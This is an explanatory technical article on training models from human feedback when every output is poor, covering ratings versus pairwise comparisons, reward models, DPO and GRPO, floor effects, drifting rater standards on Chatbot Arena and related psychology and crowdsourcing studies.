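# Extracting useful human feedback when every model output is poor

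## How does human feedback train a model, and what goes wrong when every output is poor?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what makes an output good, such as what makes a summary clear or an answer helpful. It became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

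Training on human feedback depends on differences between judgements, which can vanish early in training or on tasks far beyond the model's ability. Suppose a language model makes ten attempts at a mathematical proof and a mathematician marks each one from 1 to 5. All ten fail and get a 1, even though one sets up a workable induction and goes wrong at the third step, while another restates the problem and declares it proved. Training on these marks does not move the model towards the first attempt and away from the second. The same difficulty arises with a simulated robot that should walk but only twitches. Its trainer could give every clip the lowest mark, or could compare two clips and pick the one with slightly more forward motion.

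### Ratings and comparisons

An absolute rating scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or pass/fail, so a 4 today should mean roughly what a 4 meant last month. A comparison is a rater's judgement of which of two outputs is better, and some designs also allow ties. It gives only the order of the two outputs, so a mathematician who prefers attempt A to attempt B may think both are publishable or both are worthless.

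The ten proofs are an example of a floor effect, in which information is lost because nearly all outputs receive the lowest mark on the scale. The mathematician may see differences between the proofs but can't record them, because the scale has no mark below 1. Comparing the proofs two at a time gives 45 possible pairs, and the mathematician can pick a winner in any pair where one proof looks better than the other.

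### How judgements become a reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule for producing outputs or actions.

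The first step normally uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given outputs, usually good answers that people wrote. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes this and several other methods with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training reinforces or penalises each output. For supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so training reinforces every given output and penalises none. Someone therefore has to supply outputs worth imitating. In one variant, the model samples many answers, a filter discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. If it attempts a proof ten times and every attempt fails, the filter leaves nothing to imitate.

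Developers can train a reward model to predict absolute ratings, for instance by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If every rating in the data is 1, a reward model that outputs 1 for everything has zero error. Every output then receives the same reward, so reinforcement learning has no basis for favouring one over another.

Comparisons need an extra step, because a comparison contains no number to predict. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two hidden quality scores into the chance that a rater prefers one output to the other. If outputs *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, then

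$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

If two failed proofs have scores of −3 and −4, the difference is 1, so the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Two good proofs with scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weak model, this means that a preference between two bad outputs can carry as much information in this formula as a preference between two good ones. But we can't tell from such preferences alone, however many we collect, whether the outputs are good or bad, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

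To fit the reward model, developers show it the chosen and the rejected output of each pair and minimise

$$-\log \sigma\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from the formula above. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen output leads by one point and rises to 1.31 when it trails by one. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. In practice the reward model is often a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score.

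The reinforcement learning step then seeks a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the ideal result of that trade-off as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt *x* with output *y*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of doing so, β sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two failed proofs, the reward model scores them one point apart, and β is 0.5. The policy then becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce the higher-scoring proof as the other. The overall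 level of the scores has no effect here either, because a constant added to every reward cancels against $Z(x)$.

Under the formula, with β at 0.5, a correct proof that the reference model produces a billion times less often than some typical failure needs a reward about ten points higher to become equally likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty exists partly to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate, but for a weak model, those outputs may all be failures.

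### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains the policy directly on pairs so that it favours the chosen output over the rejected one. The commonest method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the formula above. They rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

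The last term is impractical to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

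The loss compares two ratios. The first is the probability of the chosen output $y_c$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected output $y_r$. The loss falls as the first ratio grows relative to the second. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

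DPO, like the reward model, works on the difference between two outputs. The loss falls by the same amount whether the chosen output becomes twice as likely while the rejected one stays where it was, or the chosen output becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely. The loss therefore falls whenever the chosen output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, wherever the rest of the probability goes. Developers would want the chosen output's probability to rise if it is a good answer, but if it is only the less bad of two failures, they might be content to see both become rarer, as long as something better takes their place.

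### Scoring an attempt against its group

Many developers now train models on problems where a program can check the answer, and there the feedback is often a plain pass or fail. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the policy can expect to do. GRPO lets the policy make several attempts at the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts, the group-relative advantage is

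$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards. The mean includes the attempt's own reward. Leaving it out, so as to compare each attempt only with the others, would multiply every numerator by the same constant. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

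Say two of ten attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success has an advantage of 2 and each failure −0.5. If only one attempt passes, its advantage rises to 3, the largest a success can have in a group of ten. If none passes, the attempts are an all-fail group. Every reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so each advantage would be an undefined 0/0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, describes a small constant that stabilises the standard deviation. With such a constant in the denominator, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal.

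The formula does not require pass/fail rewards. The version in *DeepSeekMath* takes its rewards from a reward model, and the paper notes that scoring outputs relative to their group suits reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between outputs to the same question. If a reward model can tell bad proofs from worse ones, a group of failures gets unequal rewards, and the advantages are no longer zero. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Two attempts with scores of −3.00 and −3.01 receive advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with scores of 5 and −5. This makes a faint signal usable if the difference reflects real quality, but if it is noise in the reward model, the policy trains on it as strongly as on a large, real difference.

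### The argument for comparisons early in training

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an undated post in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* on the website Arbital. The post was probably written before Christiano and several co-authors tested the method in 2017, because it presents the method as a proposal.

Christiano began with a rater who must score an action between 0 and 1. Such a score feels hard to give because whether an action seems good depends on what the system can do and what the alternatives were. One remedy is to spread scores over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different numbers. The scores must then be sensitive, since a system has no incentive to make a small improvement that leaves its score unchanged. They must also be consistent, since the training algorithm will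 compare scores given on different occasions. Christiano saw a tension between these demands, because a rater who tries to register slight differences in quality will find it harder to apply the same standard every time. Scoring can also add noise that a direct comparison could have avoided.

If a trainer wants a 0-to-1 scale to last until the twitching robot can run, the early clips must all score near zero, which leaves little room to show the differences between them. Spreading those clips over the whole scale makes the differences clearer, but the trainer will soon run out of higher scores for better clips and have to redefine the scale.

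*Optimizing with comparisons* proposes replacing scores with a function C(a, a′) that is positive when action *a* is better than *a′* and negative when it is worse. Its output could be as coarse as +1 or −1. During training, both actions come from the current model, and each update pushes the model towards actions that are better than its typical ones. The standard therefore rises as the model improves, and nobody has to fix a scale in advance.

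People's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no single output is best. Christiano proposed treating training as a game in which two players each submit an output and the rater's preference decides the winner. If the process converges, it reaches an equilibrium of that game, a mixture of outputs that no alternative reliably beats. Christiano considered this good enough for most purposes, even though the comparisons don't record how much better one output is. The result doesn't establish whether a model that starts with nothing but failures would reach that equilibrium.

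Christiano considered human feedback the most important application. Learning to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer seemed to him much more promising than learning to predict scores, especially in the early phases, "when all of the outputs would be pretty bad". The post reports no experiment and bases this argument on Christiano's own sense of what rating would be like. Some support came in 2017 from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare clips one to two seconds long. They remarked that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

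Both the argument and that remark concern whether raters can rank poor outputs, which is a separate question from whether a model improves by learning from the ranking. A mathematician might rank the ten failed proofs the same way every time but judge them by how tidy they look, and a model that learned from that ranking could write tidier proofs that are still wrong. Conversely, inconsistent rankings can be useful. If a rater picks the better of two attempts only 60% of the time, that still implies a gap of about 0.4 between the attempts' Bradley–Terry scores, and a reward model can recover the gap from enough independent judgements.

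## Why do absolute ratings lose information when outputs are poor?

Absolute ratings of poor outputs can lose information in two ways. The scale may not go low enough, so outputs of different quality all get the lowest rating. The rater's standard can also shift, so the same rating represents different levels of quality in March and June. Either problem can occur without the other, so adding lower ratings to the scale doesn't stop the rater's standard from shifting.

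### When the scale runs out

Statisticians often model a rating in two steps. The rater perceives the output's quality with some random error, then reports the category that contains the perceived quality. The boundaries between categories are called cutoffs. A rating of 1 shows only that perceived quality was below the lowest cutoff, a loss of information called censoring.

Suppose a mathematician rates a weak model's proofs from 1 to 5. The proofs' true quality is normally distributed, and each rating adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. The cutoff between 1 and 2 is three of these standard deviations above the average proof's quality. Perceived quality has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the cutoff is about 2.1 of its standard deviations above average, and about 1.7% of ratings are 2 or higher. An average proof gets a 2 or higher about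 once in 740 ratings, and a proof one standard deviation better in true quality does about once in 44. The mathematician would have to rate each proof dozens of times to see the difference.

Information theory measures this loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. The information in a mark is the uncertainty about the mark before anyone knows the proof's quality, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if they did know it:

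$$I = h(\bar p) - \operatorname{E}\left[h(p(q))\right], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here $p(q)$ is the chance that a proof of quality $q$ gets a 2 or better, $\bar p$ is the average of that chance over all proofs, and E is also an average over proofs. The formula treats marks 2 to 5 as a single category. With $\bar p$ at 1.7%, the mark is almost certain in advance, so the first term is only 0.124 bits. Subtracting the second term, 0.083 bits, leaves about 0.04 bits of information about the proof's quality in each rating.

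If the mathematician instead compares two proofs, with the same noise on each, the true difference in quality between two random proofs has a standard deviation of 0.71, and so does the noise in the perceived difference. Either proof is equally likely to win, so the result has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the true quality of both proofs would reduce that to 0.72 bits on average. The comparison therefore provides about 0.28 bits of information about quality, or 0.14 bits per proof read, which is more than three times as much as a rating provides.

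The result depends on the position of the cutoff:

| Lowest cutoff above the average proof | Ratings above the bottom category | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 7.9% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.23 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |

A comparison provides 0.14 bits per proof wherever the cutoff lies. A rating provides more than that once the cutoff falls to about 0.9 above the average, where roughly one rating in ten is above the bottom category. With the cutoff at the average, one rating provides as much information as a whole comparison and takes half the reading. Even then, two proofs rated separately get the same mark half the time, so a developer who needs to rank a particular pair may still prefer a comparison.

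### What finer scales and lower cutoffs repair

If the lowest cutoff stays at 1.5, even infinitely many categories above it would add only about 0.001 bits per rating, because so few ratings exceed the cutoff. New cutoffs need to be in the range of quality where most of the proofs fall. A scale with unlimited grades across the whole range would carry 0.5 bits per rating, the most that the noise allows. In this example, comparisons beat ratings only because the cutoff is too high.

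The example assumes that comparing is as noisy as rating. That probably favours ratings, since *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found less noise per judgement in comparisons across a variety of tasks. If comparisons were half as noisy as ratings, each would carry about 0.54 bits, or 0.27 bits per proof, roughly the same as a rating at the best single cutoff.

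The example also assumes that the average quality of the proofs is known. When it isn't, some of the information in a rating goes towards estimating that average, which doesn't help rank the proofs. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) report that they overlooked this at first while designing a method that chooses between ratings and comparisons. A method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will favour ratings too much if the goal is only to find the best items. The average still matters to someone training a weak model, though, because comparisons alone can't show whether the outputs are any good.

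*Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (Hu, Ahn and Jasin, 2026) describes the same loss using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an item's value can be estimated from a rating. Observing the perceived quality directly would give 1 on the paper's scale. For a rating with a single cutoff, the paper's formula gives 0.64 when the item's value is exactly at the cutoff. The average proof in the example lies three noise standard deviations below the cutoff, where the formula gives 0.015. The mathematician would need more than forty ratings of that proof to learn as much as from one rating of a proof at the cutoff.

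Real ratings show the same effect at the top of the scale. Hu and colleagues fitted their model to ratings of 200 films from the website MovieLens and compared how well different scales would identify the ten best. A five-point rating carried 0.78 units of information, while a like/dislike answer carried 0.45 because most people like all the films near the top ten. The five-point scale's advantage fell from a factor of 1.83 for finding the best five films to 1.63 for finding the best twenty, because the films near the cutoff were then closer to the line between like and dislike. A finer scale may discourage people from answering, but Hu and colleagues estimate that the five-point scale is still better if it reduces the number of completed questionnaires by less than about 40%.

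A scale doesn't always discriminate worst among poor outputs. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorted research ideas from conference submissions into four levels, from strong reject to strong accept, and ran automated scorers on them. Most kinds of scorer clearly separated strong rejects from ordinary rejects but struggled to tell the better ideas apart. A rejected submission to a leading conference may still be competent work, so the result may not apply to a model that produces only failures. Automated scorers can also give similar scores at any level of quality. For example, the AI judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave identical scores to about two-thirds of pairs on a scale from 0 to 100.

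### When the rater's standard moves

Raters can shift their own cutoffs without telling anyone, perhaps without noticing, whereas a developer who lowers a cutoff on purpose knows what changed and when. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and a hidden threshold, which allows ratings and comparisons to be combined in one model. The method estimates the threshold from the data but assumes the same threshold for every rating. If the threshold rises between March and June, the model cannot represent the change and will attribute harsher marks to worse items.

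The best evidence that such thresholds move comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes that one answer is better, that they tie or that both are bad. Unlike choosing a winner, which is a comparison, voting "both are bad" is an absolute judgment, much like giving both answers the lowest mark.

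Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the site's public log to see whether verdicts on unchanged models changed over time. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen. A frozen model was either a dated version that its vendor publishes as fixed or one with fixed, downloadable weights. They excluded names such as gemini-pro because the vendor could replace the model behind the name.

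Their model of a vote has three quantities: the perceived qualities of the two answers, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and a threshold *r*, which is the lowest quality that the voter finds acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better answer. For a fixed pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes can rise because the threshold rises or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws. It can also rise because the answers get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if they raise their threshold or look more closely, and their data can't separate the two.

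For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month. Most pairs were compared on the site for only a few months, so these estimates combine many overlapping pairs. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in mid-2023 and at least fifty in 2024. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with an average of about five months between the earlier and later votes.

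The ranking of the models was much steadier. Over 7.4 months of 2024, voters became about 14 points more likely to reject both answers. When they did choose a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a total change of more than 1.9 points in either direction. The extra "both are bad" votes would otherwise have picked a winner, and the share of ties barely changed. The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when the site had few voters and models, and had only partly recovered by December. The evidence for stable comparisons therefore comes mainly from 2024.

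### Did the voters really change?

Chen and colleagues still found a rise of 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length, in case visitors had asked harder questions over time. The rise was 1.30 points on easy, single-turn English prompts, and it appeared in each of the seven most common languages. The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so they couldn't compare verdicts on identical ones. The estimate was similar for prompts flagged in the log as recurring often, at 1.61 points, but too imprecise to rule out no change.

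A company might also have run a supposedly fixed model with different settings. The rise was 1.41 points a month for dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions and 2.12 for models with downloadable weights. It was 1.16 for models whose answers stayed about the same length, which suggests that their settings hadn't changed much. The voting page's code changed 56 times during the period, but the share also rose between changes. Across 28 variants of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and only the one for recurring prompts was not statistically significant.

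A change in who was voting by 2024 may explain part of the rise in rejections, but the same voters also seem to have rejected more over time. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that were active for at least a month, and the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. It rose by 2.30 points when the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may cover several people. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards, as their chance of rejecting both answers on their first recorded vote rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they joined.

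Given these checks, the most likely explanation is a change in the voters. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" across all votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so measuring progress by that share would have missed the improvement.

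Changing standards could also distort a reward model. If raters judge a policy's outputs throughout training and become stricter as it improves, early and late outputs may get similar ratings. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would then give them similar scores, even though the later outputs are better.

The study ends in August 2024 and concerns volunteers judging chat, so it doesn't show how fast paid raters' standards move during training. Voters rejected both answers only about 17% of the time, which is far from the case where every output is poor. The trend was about as strong for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points a month) as for the strongest third (1.75).

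Near the bottom of a scale, a modest shift in the threshold could matter. If perceived quality is normally distributed and only the threshold moved, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% means the threshold rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the proofs example, a shift of that size would raise the lowest cutoff from 1.5 to about 1.7 and cut the share of ratings above the bottom category from 1.7% to 0.8%.

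### Why standards follow experience

Psychologists have studied moving standards since long before people rated AI systems. Under adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed, people judge a stimulus against an average of what they have experienced. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write a simple version as

$$J_i = k\,(S_i - \bar S),$$

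where $J_i$ is the judgement of stimulus $S_i$, $\bar S$ is the average stimulus and *k* fits the answer to the scale. If the average output improves, an unchanged output gets a lower mark. Chen and colleagues use this theory to explain their results, with the twist that better AI from any company can raise the average.

Range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s, takes account of the whole set of stimuli. A judgement is a compromise between the stimulus's position in the range and its rank:

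$$J_i = w\,\frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{number of lower stimuli}}{N-1}.$$

Suppose a rater sees five proofs with qualities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 out of 100. The proof with a quality of 3 is 30% of the way up the range and beats three of the other four. Averaging these two measures with equal weights gives it a judgement of (0.3 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.53, slightly above the middle of the scale. Later the model improves, and the rater sees the same proof alongside proofs with qualities of 20, 40, 60 and 80. It is now the worst of the five and gets a judgement of 0.

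A rater who behaves like this won't run out of marks, because they spread even a set of failures across the scale. But the marks can't show whether the model has improved. Christiano described this tension between scores that register small differences and scores that stay consistent over time.

Tripp and Brown tested the theories by giving students 69 payments, one at a time, and asking how satisfied they were with each on a scale from 1 to 7. One group got mostly high payments with a few low ones, and the other got mostly low payments with a few high ones. The average payment was the same in both groups, so the simple adaptation-level formula predicts equal satisfaction. The group with mostly high payments was more satisfied, as range-frequency theory predicts, with an average rating of 4.49 compared with 3.77. Range-frequency theory was the better fit for 21 of 37 students, and adaptation-level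 theory was the better fit for the other 16.

The students rated payments in tokens, so the result applies to model outputs only by analogy. A weak model's outputs, which are mostly failures with an occasional success, resemble the series of mostly low payments. The rare successes widen the range, so raters place the ordinary failures near the bottom of the scale, where they have few ratings left to distinguish them.

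Raters' standards can also form quickly and persist. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort nine sets of 30 whole numbers into five ordered categories, without telling them what range to expect. How people used the categories for the first five numbers correlated with how they used them across all 30 (0.38 to 0.62), partly because the 30 include the first five. Many people also kept categories free for later numbers. After ten numbers, at least one category was empty in 137 of the 243 sets. A rater who similarly saves the top marks for a better model has fewer left for the current one.

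The theories don't specify how quickly a rater's standard changes. The four observers in *Autocorrelation in category judgement* judged each stimulus against the one just before it. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, voters didn't become harsher right after seeing a strong model, so their standard probably reflected longer experience. Slow drift like this is harder to notice within a single rating session.

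### Trainers who reward improvement

Someone who trains a system watches it improve, so their standard can shift with its performance. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells of a grid. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

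The dog's behaviour was scripted to be bad, alright or good in the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the same alright route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest. Participants whose dog had earlier been bad rewarded the first step of that route, giving an average of +9.8. Those whose dog had been alright or good punished the same step, giving averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

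To learn from such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH, which interprets feedback as an advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after action *a* in situation *s*, and $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from the current policy. A mediocre action has a positive advantage for a bad policy and a negative one for a good policy. The group-relative advantage in GRPO follows the same idea, but the algorithm subtracts the baseline, while in COACH the trainer has already subtracted it mentally.

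The experiment only partly fits this interpretation. An alright step from a dog that was already alright matches its usual behaviour, so its advantage should be near zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog against what they wanted as well as against what it had done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version of the algorithm that is closer to this, treating feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy.

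An algorithm that treats feedback as absolute can go wrong even when every reward is positive. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, an older method that learns a fixed reward for each action in each situation. They gave a wheeled robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a smaller reward than before. TAMER therefore lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot drove forward. COACH, by contrast, strengthens an action after any positive reward.

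COACH learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of its designers. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform suboptimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges. Feedback against a moving standard can therefore still teach a model, provided the algorithm accounts for the movement.

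### Using frozen references as anchors

To keep the meaning of marks fixed, developers can measure how far the standard has moved and correct for it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before the correction, a typical model seemed to get worse, with its share of "both are bad" votes rising by 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting those estimates reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, and the number of models with a statistically significant rise fell from 17 to three. The drift was therefore largely common to all the models, which is why votes on some models could be used to correct for it in others.

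In training, a developer could mix the same saved outputs into every batch sent to raters. If the raters accept 30% of the saved outputs in March and 20% in June, their standard has changed, and the developer can adjust the other ratings to account for it. Saved outputs would be a stricter anchor than frozen models, which still produce new answers to new prompts. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking raters to judge separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable. They caution that developers shouldn't always remove this drift in standards, because people's needs may have risen.

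The floor effect limits the choice of anchor. In the proofs example, if the cutoff rises from 1.5 to 1.7, the number of proofs marked above 1 in a typical saved set of a hundred falls from about two to one, which is too small a change to detect. In a set of a hundred saved proofs with a true quality of 1.5, it falls from about 50 to 34. A useful anchor therefore has to be close to the cutoff in quality. A model whose outputs are all poor can't produce one, so the developer would have to get it from a stronger model or from people.

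## Can people and AI judges still rank poor outputs?

When every output is poor, ratings can all land on the lowest score. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they help a weak model only if raters can tell its outputs apart. In experiments, both people and AI judges have ranked outputs that ratings did not distinguish. Their accuracy falls as the outputs become more alike, which is a problem early in training, when a model may mostly repeat the same few mistakes.

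### Comparing instead of scoring

Shah and colleagues tested whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare things than when they score them. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. If someone put one distance at 300 miles and the next at 500, that counted as picking the second. A tie counted as half an error.

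| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
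| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The images and taglines have no correct answers, so their error rates show how often people contradicted one another.

People made fewer errors when comparing in all seven tasks, by 2 to 29 percentage points. Those who estimated distances ordered them barely better than chance, which would give a 50% error rate, while those who compared distances were right about five times in six. People did poorly in both formats with spelling mistakes, and a comparison can't help much if the rater doesn't notice the difference.

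The people who compared also finished sooner in every task, but each of their answers covered two items, so they gave half as many. A single comparison took about as long as a single score in most tasks, and longer for taglines. Comparing therefore saves time when someone has to get through a fixed set of outputs once.

In theory, scores should be at least as useful as comparisons, because you can derive a ranking from scores but can't recover scores from a single comparison. That argument assumes that people compare two items by mentally scoring each one. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested this on six of the seven tasks, using 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from scores. If both came from the same mental process, a difference as large as the one they found would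 arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so people evidently compare items in some other way.

### How accurate do comparisons need to be?

A score can convey more information than a comparison, which has only two possible answers, so the format with fewer errors per judgement isn't necessarily better. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off with a noisy rater like the one in the proofs example, except that scores can take any value and comparisons have their own level of noise.

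Suppose raters make *n* judgements, spread evenly over *d* items. With enough judgements, the worst-case squared error per item, using the best possible method of estimation, is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: at most } C\,\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ measure the noise in scores and comparisons, and *C* depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. A lower limit on the error from comparisons has the same form with a much smaller constant. Both errors grow with the number of items and shrink with the number of judgements in the same way. Comparisons are therefore more accurate if their noise is low enough, and collecting more judgements of both kinds doesn't change which method is more accurate.

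The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold. In the proof, *C* is at least 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to outperform scores only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. In practice, a much smaller advantage may be enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) later sharpened the bounds and extended them to a broad class of models, including Bradley–Terry, but left the constants unknown. The original paper's advice is to run a small trial on items with known answers, measure the noise in each format and then choose between them.

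The researchers also pooled the answers of five people at a time in three of the tasks. Comparisons produced estimates with about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores had a slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), where the two formats were about equally noisy. But comparisons ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.55 with comparisons against 0.09 with scores for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. Someone who wants to reinforce the better of two failed attempts needs to know their order more than the exact difference in quality between them.

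Because people could enter any distance, none of these tasks had a floor, so the advantage of comparing came from how people judge.

### Ranking failed freelance projects

The clearest test of judgment when outputs are poor is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gave AI agents 230 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. A professional had already completed each project, typically in about 11.5 hours. Evaluators looked at the client's brief, the professional's work and the agent's work, and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

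Of the six agents, Manus had the highest pass rate, at 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.8%, or about six projects against two. If eight successes were divided at random between two equally good agents, the split would be at least this uneven 29% of the time. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence that Manus was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even weaker evidence for any ranking of the four agents in between.

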